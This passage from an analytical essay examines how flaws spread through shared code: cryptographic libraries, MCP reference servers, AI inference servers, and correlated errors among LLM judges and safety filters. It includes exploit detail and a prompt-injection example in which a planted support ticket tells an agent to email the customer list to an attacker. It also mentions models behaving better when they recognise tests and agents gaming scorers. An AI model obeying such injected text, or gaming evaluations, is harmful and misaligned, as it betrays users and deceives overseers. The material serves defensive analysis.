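Imitated flaws are the hardest to trace, because searching for the faulty lines won't find them. Ed25519, a popular algorithm for digital signatures, is an example. MystenLabs' *ed25519-unsafe-libs* lists 45 libraries whose signing functions let a program supply the secret key and the public key separately. Part of each signature is a number

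$$S = r + h \times s$$

where *s* is the secret, *r* depends on the secret key and the message, and *h* depends partly on the public key. Suppose an attacker gets a program to sign one message twice, with a different public key each time. Only *h* changes, so the attacker can subtract one signature from the other and solve for the secret (the real arithmetic is modulo a large prime, but the argument is the same):

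$$s = \frac{S_1 - S_2}{h_1 - h_2}$$

Between the announcement and May 2023, eight of the 45 libraries fixed the flaw. The others may have judged the risk small, since an attack works only if a program lets an outsider influence the public key. The flaw also isn't trivial to fix, and *Double Public Key Signing Function Oracle Attack on EdDSA Software Implementations* (Grierson, 2023) discusses attempts that failed. MystenLabs doesn't trace where each library got its design, so some may have copied code as well.

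### SHA-3: a sound standard and a faulty program

A hash function reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint, which programs use to check that nobody has changed the file. NIST chose one of its standard hash functions, SHA-3, through a public competition. In January 2011, the team that went on to win submitted updated code for the final round. That code contained a serious flaw that became public only in 2022. *A Vulnerability in Implementations of SHA-3, SHAKE, EdDSA, and Other NIST-Approved Algorithms* (Mouha and Celi, 2023) describes the flaw in detail.

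A program can feed a long file to the hash function in pieces. The code collects the bytes into blocks, which hold 144 bytes in one version of SHA-3, and has to check how much of each new piece fits. In simplified form, the check looked like this:

```
amount = bytes left in this piece          (stored as a 32-bit number)
if amount + already_in_block > block_size:
    amount = block_size - already_in_block
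add that many bytes to the block
```

A 32-bit number can't go above 4,294,967,295. If the block already holds one byte and the next piece has 4,294,967,295 bytes, the sum is one over the limit and wraps around to zero. Zero is less than 144, so the piece passes the size check, and the program writes about four gigabytes into a space meant for 144 bytes. Mouha and Celi built a file that used this flaw to run an attacker's code on the victim's computer.

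*How the SHA-3 Buffer Overflow Was Found using KLEE* (Mouha, 2024) shows the repair, which mainly replaces the addition with a subtraction. The program now compares the length of the piece with the space left in the block (143 bytes in this example), and the subtraction that gives this space can't wrap round.

The written standard never had this flaw, since it defines the fingerprint and not how a program should count bytes. But the makers of the programming languages Python and PHP had copied the designers' code into their own. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists Python 3.6 to 3.10 and several years of PHP releases as affected, along with packages for Python and Ruby. Python's maintainers had to fix their copy, and then everyone who used Python had to update it. A post on Python's mailing list, *SHA3 vulnerability and upcoming Python patches for 3.7*, notes that support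 for version 3.6 had ended, so nobody expected a fix for it.

If developers had written their own programs from the standard, this flaw would not have spread, but their code might have had other flaws. Mouha reports bugs in the code for 24 of the 51 first-round entries in the SHA-3 competition and two of the five finalists. Apple's own cryptography library had a different bug, which made 11 of its 12 hash functions run forever on inputs of four gigabytes or more.

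### KyberSlash: one division, twelve libraries

Kyber is an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, and NIST has standardised a version of it as ML-KEM. The official reference code avoided the usual ways of leaking a secret through timing, but it divided secret numbers by 3329, a constant in Kyber's mathematics. *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the timing of these divisions could reveal the key.

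Processors take longer to divide some numbers than others. A compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) usually replaces division by a constant with a multiplication, so programmers could reasonably expect this not to matter here. But gcc's common setting for making programs small generally turns this replacement off. One division instruction takes up less space than the several that would replace it, as Kudelski Security explains. Some compilers keep the division even when optimising for speed, according to Symbolic Software (2023).

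When Kyber decrypts a message, it works out each bit by doubling a secret number, adding 1,664 and dividing by 3,329. On one Arm chip that Bernstein and colleagues measured, the division takes three processor cycles if the secret number is 832 (so 3,328 is divided) and five if it is 833 (so 3,330 is divided). An attacker can't time a single division, but can send many specially built messages and measure how long each takes to decrypt.

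The first leak, KyberSlash1, was in the decryption step above. The reference code contained a second leak, KyberSlash2, in a step that encrypts the decrypted message again to check for tampering.

| Leak | Processor | Decryptions timed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| KyberSlash1 | Arm Cortex-A7 (Raspberry Pi 2) | 1,835,008 | 10 of 10 |
| KyberSlash2 | Arm Cortex-M4 | 24,576 | 10 of 10 |
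| KyberSlash2 | Arm Cortex-A55 | 36,864,000 | 1 of 1 |

Each attack on the Raspberry Pi took two to four hours and required the attacker to run a program on the same computer. The attacks on the Cortex-M4, a small processor for embedded devices, took under four minutes and also worked when a separate device measured the timing.

The specification describes one of the affected steps as a division followed by rounding. A developer working from the text alone could easily have written the same line, so the problem wasn't only in the code.

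The first repair came on 1 December 2023, described only as a way to stop compilers from using the division instruction. According to a security advisory for one of the affected libraries, reproduced by Miggo, the Kyber team didn't announce it as a security patch. Other projects had little reason to hurry until Bernstein, who had found the problem independently, reported it publicly two weeks later. On 30 December, Ravi (2023) announced in *New Vulnerability Announcement on Variable Time Kyber Implementations* that several repaired versions still contained the second leak, so maintainers who had reacted quickly had to repair their code again.

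Bernstein and colleagues list twelve libraries that applied patches: AWS-LC, Botan, CIRCL, crystals-go, kyber-k2so, kyberlib, liboqs, pqcrypto-kyber, PQClean, pqm4, pypqc and zig. They didn't investigate whether attackers could have exploited each library. Some other implementations never contained the problematic divisions, including one in Jasmin, a language close to machine code that leaves far fewer decisions to a compiler.

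RustSec, which publishes security notices for the Rust programming language, lists no repaired version of the package pqc_kyber. A volunteer offered its maintainers the official fix in February 2024, but the offer was still open on the Argyle-Software project page that May. Someone else had published a corrected fork under another name, which helps only users who find out about it and switch.

### Anthropic's reference servers

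The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for AI agents to use outside tools and data. An MCP server is a small program that gives an agent a particular ability, such as searching a database. Anthropic introduced the protocol, which has since moved to the Linux Foundation, and published reference servers to show developers how to write their own.

The reference server for the SQLite database pasted users' text straight into database commands, so someone could write text that ended one command and started another, a well-known attack called SQL injection. The engineers who wrote the server hadn't followed OWASP's main advice for preventing this, which for more than a decade has been to send the command and the user's text separately.

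Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* gives a customer support example. An attacker submits a support ticket containing a hidden command, which creates a second ticket already marked "open". The second ticket contains an instruction for the AI agent to email the customer list to the attacker. If the agent trusts everything in its own database, it may send the email.

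Anthropic archived the code on 29 May 2025, after people had copied it more than 5,000 times. Trend Micro reported the flaw privately in June. Anthropic replied that the code was an archived demonstration, so the flaw was "out of scope", and that it planned no repair. The number of copies measures exposure rather than harm, because some copiers probably never ran the SQLite server, and Trend Micro, which sells security products, doesn't show how many used it in a live service.

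The server for another database, Postgres, was supposed to let agents read data without changing it. It opened a read-only session before running each command. But if the text began with `COMMIT;`, the database closed that session and ran whatever followed, including a command to delete every table. Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Anthropic releases the server with the flaw |
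| 27 November 2024 | A researcher reports the flaw |
| 1 April 2025 | Datadog reports it independently and supplies a repair |
| 9 April 2025 | Zed Industries repairs its fork on the day Datadog contacts it |
| 29 May 2025 | Anthropic repairs its source code and archives the project |
| 10 July 2025 | Anthropic deprecates the server |

A package can deliver a fix quickly, but only if someone publishes it. Anthropic never released the repaired code as a package, and the fork was safer than the original. In August, the faulty npm package was still getting 21,000 downloads a week.

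The security company Cyata reported three flaws in Anthropic's server for Git, a system for tracking changes to code. Anthropic removed one feature and released the fixes in December 2025, six months after the report. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) quotes Cyata's chief executive, Shahar Tal, as calling the server the one "developers are expected to copy".

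### A flaw or a feature?

In April 2026, a dispute began over MCP's official development kits, which developers use to build MCP software. The kits can start a server on the same computer as the application by running whatever command is in the application's settings. If an application lets strangers edit those settings, they can run any command on that computer.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a design decision, made in kits with more than 150 million downloads, that exposed up to 200,000 servers. According to its technical account, the kits behave this way in every programming language, so one design choice reached developers who shared no code. The researchers ran commands on six companies' live services and helped fix many projects, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*.

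Anthropic classified the behaviour as expected, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sharply criticises the company. That position is defensible, because this part of the kit is meant to start programs, and a developer who runs a command on their own laptop isn't attacking anyone. LiteLLM, which makes software for sending requests to many companies' models, had to fix its own product. But LiteLLM (2026) points out that an attacker would already have needed a valid key to reach the affected code.

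OX proposed four changes, including a list of allowed commands and a setting that developers would have to switch on before using commands with changeable parts. The setting seems worth the inconvenience. It would reach applications through an ordinary update and make their developers think about who controls the command. Without it, each application's developers have to discover the danger for themselves. The drawback is that some working programs would stop until someone changed them, the same difficulty that kept Android's bad encryption default in place.

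### ShadowMQ: "Adapted from vLLM"

An inference server is a program that runs an AI model and answers requests for it. Large ones spread the work over several computers that exchange data. In 2024, the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack did this with pickle, Python's built-in format for packing data. Unpacking a pickle can run code hidden inside it, and Llama Stack accepted pickles over the network without checking who had sent them.

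*ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) reports that Oligo then found nearly identical code in other inference servers. One faulty file in the SGLang project begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM"; vLLM is another affected server. Modular's Max Server had borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang.

| Project | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with a safer format |
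| vLLM | Made a newer, safe engine the default |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check on who sent each message |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with a safer format |
| SGLang | Made incomplete repairs |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | Left the flaw unrepaired |

Lumelsky attributes the whole pattern to copying, but gives specific evidence only for SGLang and Modular. Some of the other developers may have made the mistake independently, because the messaging library they used offers a convenient function that unpacks pickles, and its documentation has no warning. Oligo found thousands of open connections of this type on the public internet. Some clearly belonged to inference servers in live use, though the software behind an open connection doesn't necessarily have the flaw.

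### Security tools as a way in

The flaws described so far were all accidents. But in 2026, attackers put harmful code into packages that developers trusted, including some security or safety tools.

In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, a free program that scans software for known weaknesses. On 24 March, they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were built to steal passwords and keys and stayed on PyPI for about 40 minutes. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, connected the two incidents the same day. In its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM says it believes the attack began with Trivy, which it ran automatically as a security check on its own code.

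Attackers appear to have got into LiteLLM through a sensible security practice that it was following. Trend Micro explains that scanners are attractive targets because they need to read so much of what they scan, including settings that may contain passwords. AI safety tools often need similar access. A test harness holds the keys to the models it tests, and a filter reads users' messages. Even without an attacker, a LiteLLM bug that the company reported in March could write customers' keys into its logs when a custom safety filter returned the full request.

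In May, attackers added malicious code to guardrails-ai, an AI safety package that developers use to check a language model's inputs and outputs. OSV's public vulnerability database lists the affected version as 0.10.1 (*MAL-2026-3607*, 2026). That version stole passwords and used them to spread to any other packages its victim could publish. The Hacker News (2026) lists packages from Mistral AI and several other organisations among those hit by the same campaign.

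These attacks complicate the usual advice to install updates promptly. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected in March because it specified exact versions of the packages it used. But a team that never updates those versions will keep every old flaw in them. Waiting a day or two before installing routine updates would have avoided the March attack, and teams could still install urgent security fixes immediately.

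After March, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images so that users could check that they came from the company, and it planned further measures to let users verify each release. On 21 October, an attacker got control of the release system, and LiteLLM said its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version. Signing protects users from fake or altered files, but not when an attacker controls the system that signs them.

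### Why "not for production" didn't work

Trend Micro acknowledges that Anthropic had clearly labelled its SQLite server as a reference implementation that nobody should use in a live service. Users who ignored the label bear some of the responsibility.

But someone who installs a package by name or gets the code from a colleague's project may never read the label. The server worked equally well for people who ignored the warning and people who only tried it out. Calling something a reference implementation also invites people to copy it, as developers did with the SHA-3 and Kyber teams' code.

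The label also did not name an alternative. A developer who needed to connect an agent to Postgres in August 2025 could read that Anthropic's server was unsuitable, but would have had to find Zed's repaired fork elsewhere. RustSec's notice about pqc_kyber is more useful because it names both a corrected fork and a maintained alternative.

Demonstration code could enforce the restriction itself. For instance, a demonstration server could open only a bundled sample database until the user changed a setting with a name like "allow_real_data". Developers could still bypass the restriction, but they would notice they were doing so.

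### Preventing flaws and finding them sooner

After the SHA-3 flaw, Python 3.11 used a small, very slow replacement for the affected code, according to the project's own record (CPython, 2023). In May 2023, the maintainers moved to code from HACL*, a library with mathematical proofs of several properties, including that it never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. AdaCore's *Avoiding Vulnerabilities in Crypto Code with SPARK* (2022), written by a developer of another SHA-3 library, explains how SPARK, a language that supports such proofs, kept the same problems out of that library. AdaCore sells tools for SPARK, but the claim is plausible because those tools check for this sort of overflow.

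Proofs depend on what people choose to prove. Some of the KyberSlash researchers found the first leak while verifying a new version of Kyber. They had marked each value as secret or public, and their tool immediately flagged a division of a secret value. It missed the second leak because they had wrongly marked the value being divided as public. Bernstein and colleagues also warn that a compiler can introduce a leak even when the source code passed every check.

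Automated searches take much less work. Mouha used KLEE, a program that explores many possible inputs at once, to check whether hashing a message in two pieces kept the same count of leftover bytes as hashing it in one. It found the SHA-3 bug in about a second. The flaw had lasted more than eleven years because nobody had run that check. Mouha and Celi also turned the problem into a test that feeds a hash function one byte, followed by 4,294,967,295 more. Anyone can run the test on any implementation of SHA-3, so it can find the flaw in copies the designers don't know about.

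To find timing leaks, Bernstein and colleagues adapted a tool called Valgrind and ran it on 1,283 implementations in 87 minutes, using a powerful server. A wider search then found 556 suspicious lines in 139 implementations. The researchers haven't analysed all of these lines, and some may be harmless.

### Reaching people with copies

Authors rarely know who has copied their code, so they can't notify those people of a flaw. After KyberSlash, Bernstein set up a public website that recorded which libraries had the flaw and which had fixed it. The site's advice to maintainers was to patch without waiting for proof that anyone could exploit it. The site seems to have worked well for active projects, but it couldn't make inactive ones respond.

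People who copy code can make later fixes easier to find and apply by recording where the code came from. *Algorithm implementations used by the hashlib module*, a note in Python's source code, says maintainers should never edit the HACL* files by hand. A script fetches the files and records which version it took, so maintainers can bring in a correction by running the script again. Even the comment "Adapted from vLLM" is useful, because anyone who hears about a flaw in vLLM can search for those words.

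LiteLLM now plans to release fixes for its worst flaws privately before making them public. The company argues that attackers with AI agents can quickly use a published fix to work out how to exploit systems that haven't installed it. That is a serious concern, but everyone who has copied the code without LiteLLM's knowledge will miss the private release and learn about the flaw at the same time as the attackers.

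Security flaws get numbered entries in databases such as NVD, and scanners can warn developers whose software matches one. Flaws in safety tests spread by the same routes, but there seems to be no comparable database for them. When UK AISI fixed scoring code in Inspect that marked correct answers as wrong if they were in bold, teams that used Inspect as a package could get the fix by updating. A team that had copied the scorer into its own harness would have had to come across the release notes to learn about it. A public list could record which versions of a scorer were wrong, on which kinds of answer, and whether the errors made models look safer or more dangerous, so that anyone about to rely on an old score could check it.

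## One shared implementation or several

When Inspect's multiple-choice code marked answers in bold as wrong, the error reached every organisation that relied on the code. If each had written its own scorer, some would have avoided that error and others would have made different ones. Sharing code therefore changes how errors are distributed across organisations, and may also change how many there are.

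### Ten organisations and a 5% risk

Suppose ten organisations each run a refusal test, and any program for running it has a 5% chance of having a serious flaw. The expected number of organisations with a flawed test is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, whether they share one program or each write their own.

Suppose ten groups need the same test, and any implementation of it has a 5% chance of being flawed. If each group writes its own and their mistakes are unrelated, there is a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one group has a flawed test, but almost no chance that all ten do. If they share one implementation, there is a 95% chance that no group has a flawed test and a 5% chance that all ten do.

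The variance measures how far the number of flawed tests tends to stray from its average. For *n* organisations, each with probability *p* of a flaw, it is

$$np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

where ρ is the correlation between any two organisations' flaws. It is 0 if the flaws are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together.

| Programs in use | Expected number of flawed tests | Chance of at least one | Chance of all ten | Variance |
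|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent programs | 0.5 | 40% | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.475 |
| Two independent programs, five users each | 0.5 | 9.75% | 0.25% | 2.375 |
| One shared program | 0.5 | 5% | 5% | 4.75 |
| One shared program, better reviewed | 0.1 | 1% | 1% | 0.99 |

The last row assumes that the ten organisations pool the time they would have spent checking ten programs, and that this cuts the risk of a flaw to 1%. The average number of flawed tests then falls by four-fifths. The only important advantage separate programs still have is that they almost never all fail at once.

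How much that matters depends on how harm grows with the number of flawed tests. If ten flawed tests do ten times as much harm as one, the reviewed program is clearly better. But ten may do more than ten times the harm, because nobody has a working test that could expose the problem. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number, so ten flawed tests do 100 times as much harm as one. The expected harm is then 0.725 for separate programs, 5 for the unreviewed shared program and 1 for the reviewed one. Review would have to reduce the risk of a flaw in the shared program to below 0.725% for sharing to be safer.

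### Heartbleed

The best-measured failure of shared code is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, which popular web servers such as Apache and Nginx use for HTTPS. In March 2012, OpenSSL released a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends some text and its length, and the second sends the text back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length matched the text. An attacker could send one word, give its length as 64,000 bytes, and receive the word followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the site's secret key.

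*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimated that the flaw initially exposed 24–55% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular websites. At least 44 of the top 100 sites were vulnerable. Few sites used the vulnerable feature, but administrators couldn't turn it off in a settings file and had to rebuild OpenSSL to remove it.

OpenSSL was not well reviewed, despite its many users. The flaw was in released versions for two years before a Google employee and a security firm found it independently, twelve days apart. Sharing an implementation improves review only if somebody does the reviewing, and OpenSSL had little money to pay for it.

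OpenSSL announced the flaw and released a fix on 7 April 2014, and attacks began within a day. After 48 hours, all of the top 100 sites had installed a fix, but about 11% of HTTPS sites in the top million were still vulnerable. In early June, 3% still were.

Site owners also needed to replace their certificates, since attackers might have copied the secret keys. Durumeric and colleagues followed the servers that were still vulnerable after two days. Within a month of the announcement, 73% had the fix, but only 10% of the vulnerable sites had new certificates. Of those, 14% had kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014) found a higher replacement rate, up to 27% after three weeks, probably because it also counted sites that had reacted immediately. Either way, far more sites installed the software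 update than replaced their certificates, a step that owners had to think of on their own.

Heartbleed didn't affect sites that used encryption code other than OpenSSL, including most of those on Microsoft's web server. Daniel Geer, a security specialist, argued in Lawfare's *Heartbleed as Metaphor* that OpenSSL wasn't widespread enough to count as a full monoculture, and that a flaw in every server and every visitor's browser would have been far worse.

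A shared flaw can at least get fixed faster if it becomes famous. In 2008, researchers found that Debian, a version of Linux, shipped a copy of OpenSSL that picked its keys from only a few hundred thousand possibilities. Administrators fixed Heartbleed faster than they had fixed Debian's flaw, and Durumeric and colleagues think the publicity helped. They also wrote to operators whose servers were still vulnerable after three weeks, which raised the rate of patching by 47%.

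### The argument about Windows

Geer had been arguing against monoculture since 2003, when the target was Microsoft. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warns about worms, programs that spread from one computer to the next without help. If nearly all computers have the same flaws, the same attack works on nearly every computer a worm reaches, and each infected computer can attack the next. Spare computers are no protection if they have the flaw too. Patches often come out in time but aren't installed. The Slammer worm, for example, used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier.

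The report proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or critical industry. This limit corresponds to the row with two programs in the example of ten organisations. The chance that all ten fail drops from 5% with one program to 0.25% with two, while the chance that at least five fail nearly doubles. The report's publisher, a trade association, had campaigned against Microsoft's dominance for years but said that the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

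Many of the replies were about cost. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith pointed out that an airline standardises its fleet, despite the risk that a design defect will ground one type of aircraft, because a standard fleet is cheaper to buy, run and maintain. This is a good argument for sharing something that experts have examined thoroughly, but a weaker one for sharing software in general because, as Geer later noted, aircraft suppliers have to prove that they won't make the same mistake twice.

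Bradner (2004), who wrote the IETF's rule requiring two implementations, called the warnings about monoculture "accurate but irrelevant" because an organisation that wanted variety had hardly more than three operating systems to choose from.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later found flaws in its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010), he observed that the Storm worm had infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates, so the real correlation is well below 1. He also argued that one system set up by experts is safer than two set up by people who know each of them less well, and that two systems are little better than one. The table suggests that he was too pessimistic about two, at least if their flaws are independent. But he was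 considering a network that an attacker can damage by breaking into either system, so a second system adds another way in.

The US Air Force faced this choice when it decided to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. Birman and Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported on an expert workshop about the plan. They concluded that a monoculture protects against setup mistakes, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully. However, it also makes flaws in the software itself more dangerous. They believed setup mistakes were the more common weakness, though they had no data to confirm it, and advised the Air Force to go ahead. They also recommended software that randomly rearranges its layout in memory on each computer, so that an attack designed for one copy often crashes another instead of taking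 it over.

AI safety tests can go wrong through setup mistakes or software flaws. Forgetting to name a grader is a setup mistake that a shared package with better defaults would prevent. The bold-answer error was a flaw in the software, and sharing the software spread it.

### Programs that fail together

Separate programs protect people only to the extent that their programmers make different mistakes. Engineers once hoped to rely on this in N-version programming, in which several teams each write a version of the same program and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this idea directly.

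In one experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same description, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version passed 200 trial cases and then ran on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

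Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give the wrong answer after a computer rounds the numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for only one of the two angles (0° and 180°) that such points can form. Students from both universities made these mistakes, so a common teacher can't be the whole explanation. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that different people make mistakes in the same places.

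The experiment used short programs for a single problem, written by students, most of whom had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said that separate versions might still be useful, though less so than the theory predicted. Supporters of the technique objected anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what the experiment had done.

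Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used the original description, and 48 versions passed the trial cases. At least two versions failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if the versions had been independent. Voting still helped. On average, a single version failed 387 times and a group of three failed 131 times, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. However, the paper's numbers imply that with independent versions, an average group would have failed less than once in the million cases.

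Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the description. Knight and Leveson had examined the same kinds of failure and didn't blame the description. If Ron and colleagues are right, rewriting the description would prevent some failures that extra programs can't.

Independence is even harder to establish for very rare failures. The NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argued that no practical experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. The same limit would apply to a claim that two safety filters will never both miss a request for help with a biological weapon.

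### Language models make similar mistakes

Many AI safety tools use one model to judge another, so the independence of models matters as much as the independence of code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so they may be less reliable checks on one another.

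Newer studies found similar patterns in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is loose.

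Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel of judges is really worth. Nine models from seven families decided such things as whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

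$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

where *k* is the number of judges. The divisor is the same factor that inflates the variance in the example of ten organisations. By this formula, the second judge adds 0.44 of a vote and the ninth adds 0.04.

On the main set of questions, the panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli chose many questions on which people disagree, so some of the answers counted as errors are defensible readings. But differences in difficulty between questions explained only a small part of the gap between 72% and 94%.

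Choosing judges from different companies may reduce shared errors only slightly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls company labels weak evidence of independence, because companies train on overlapping text, copy from common base models and evaluate against the same tests. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used simple classifiers called probes to read 15 models' verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly.

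### What a second filter adds

The formula that Gorbett and colleagues used shows why. If two checkers miss harmful items at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share that both miss is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The classifier in the earlier example missed 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9,990 harmless ones. The company now adds a second, equally good classifier and blocks anything either one flags.

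| Second classifier | Harmful prompts that both miss |
|---|---|
| Errors independent of the first | 10 |
| Correlation of 0.26 | 33 |
| Correlation of 0.36 | 42 |
| Correlation of 0.36, but both classifiers miss only 5% | 20 |

The second classifier helps in every row, but making both classifiers more accurate helps more than choosing a less similar second classifier. Adding a second classifier also causes more false alarms. If these also have a correlation of 0.36, the pair blocks about 16,300 harmless prompts.

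The correlations in the table come from tests of true and false statements, and correlations between safety filters may differ. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard disagree often enough to seem like a good pair, but a company that ran both would partly be enforcing two different lists of harms. Llama Guard and Aegis Guard, which is derived from it, would probably be a worse pair.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. They give two models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. A tester could ask two graders whether an answer is a refusal and, separately, whether it isn't. But the check can't catch graders that are wrong without contradicting themselves, and people are most likely to trust those graders.

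### Harm from a tool that works

A shared algorithm can do harm even without a hidden flaw. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), the best-known study of this in hiring, found that firms can end up worse off if they all use the same algorithm.

An invented case shows how this can happen. Two firms hire in turn from three applicants, only one of whom is strong. A shared algorithm ranks the strong applicant first 60% of the time, and second or third 20% of the time each. The first firm takes the top name and the second takes the next name on the same list, so one of them hires the strong applicant 80% of the time. If each firm instead makes its own assessment, which puts the strong applicant first only 55% of the time, the second firm has a fresh chance to pick the strong applicant when the first picks wrongly. One of them then hires the strong applicant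 85% of the time, even though each firm's assessment is less accurate than the algorithm.

Kim and colleagues simulated a related problem with real CVs. Each of 20 firms picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% would have been left out. Some of these exclusions may have been fair, because the applicants were unsuitable for the job. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is more reassuring. It sets a limit on the total loss in its own model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk there, but leaves the question open for other models, including Kleinberg and Raghavan's.

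AI models often go through several rounds of testing, though their developers don't compete for a single pool of applicants. An outside evaluator who runs the developer's own package on a model that has already passed it is like the second firm using the same list. A different test, even a slightly worse one, could find more problems than repeating the first.

### When a second implementation is worth its cost

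One shared implementation is usually better when people agree on the right result, most failures come from misuse, and fixes reach users quickly. Encryption, sandboxes, log formats and text-matching scorers all meet these conditions fairly well. Experts can test such code against known answers or prove that it has certain properties, and ten hurried versions would probably contain more mistakes in total than one shared version.

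Splitting the effort between several implementations can easily do more harm than good. Suppose ten organisations each run a test, and a review budget can fund either one shared program with a 1% risk of a serious flaw or two programs with a 2% risk each, used by five organisations apiece. Two programs double the expected number of flawed tests, from 0.1 to 0.2. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten tests are flawed falls from 1% to 0.04%, which may justify the increase. If the flaws have a correlation of 0.3, that chance falls only to about 0.6%.

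A second implementation is more valuable as a check on the first. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 system in which two programs controlled parts of the wings. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew could land without it. On a Swedish railway, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Neither system had to determine which program was right, because there was a safe response to any disagreement. AI developers often have a safe response too. They can run two scorers on the same answers and delay the release until somebody has read the answers on which the scorers differ. Everyone who uses the scorer benefits even if only one organisation does this.

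A second implementation also gives somebody a reason to write down what the first one does, which nobody did for Web SQL. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that writing *N* versions of a program used to cost about *N* times as much as writing one, and that language models have greatly reduced the cost of each version.

But inexpensive reimplementations don't fix a mistake in what the code is supposed to do. If ten laboratories each wrote their own program to run the StrongREJECT prompts, all ten would miss any kind of harmful request that the prompts leave out. For a refusal test, the money is probably better spent on a second set of prompts and a second grading rule, written by people who haven't seen the originals.

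## When models know the published tests

A second set of prompts is a useful check only until models learn it too. Language models learn from text on the internet, which may include the tests that people later run on them. Cryptographers, by contrast, can publish an encryption method along with every test of it, because its security depends on a secret key and encryption software doesn't behave differently once its test cases are online.

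Publishing a test can spoil its results in several ways. The questions can end up in a model's training data. A model may recognise the kind of test and behave better than it would with real users. An agent can also exploit a fault in the scoring code to earn a high score without doing the task.

### Test questions in the training data

Suppose a model helps with 20% of harmful requests, but training has taught it to refuse half of StrongREJECT's published prompts. It would help with only about 10% of the test's prompts, but would be no safer with requests from outside the test.

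*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately put test questions into training data. The models memorised the questions and used them. In one translation experiment, the larger model's scores rose more than the smaller model's.

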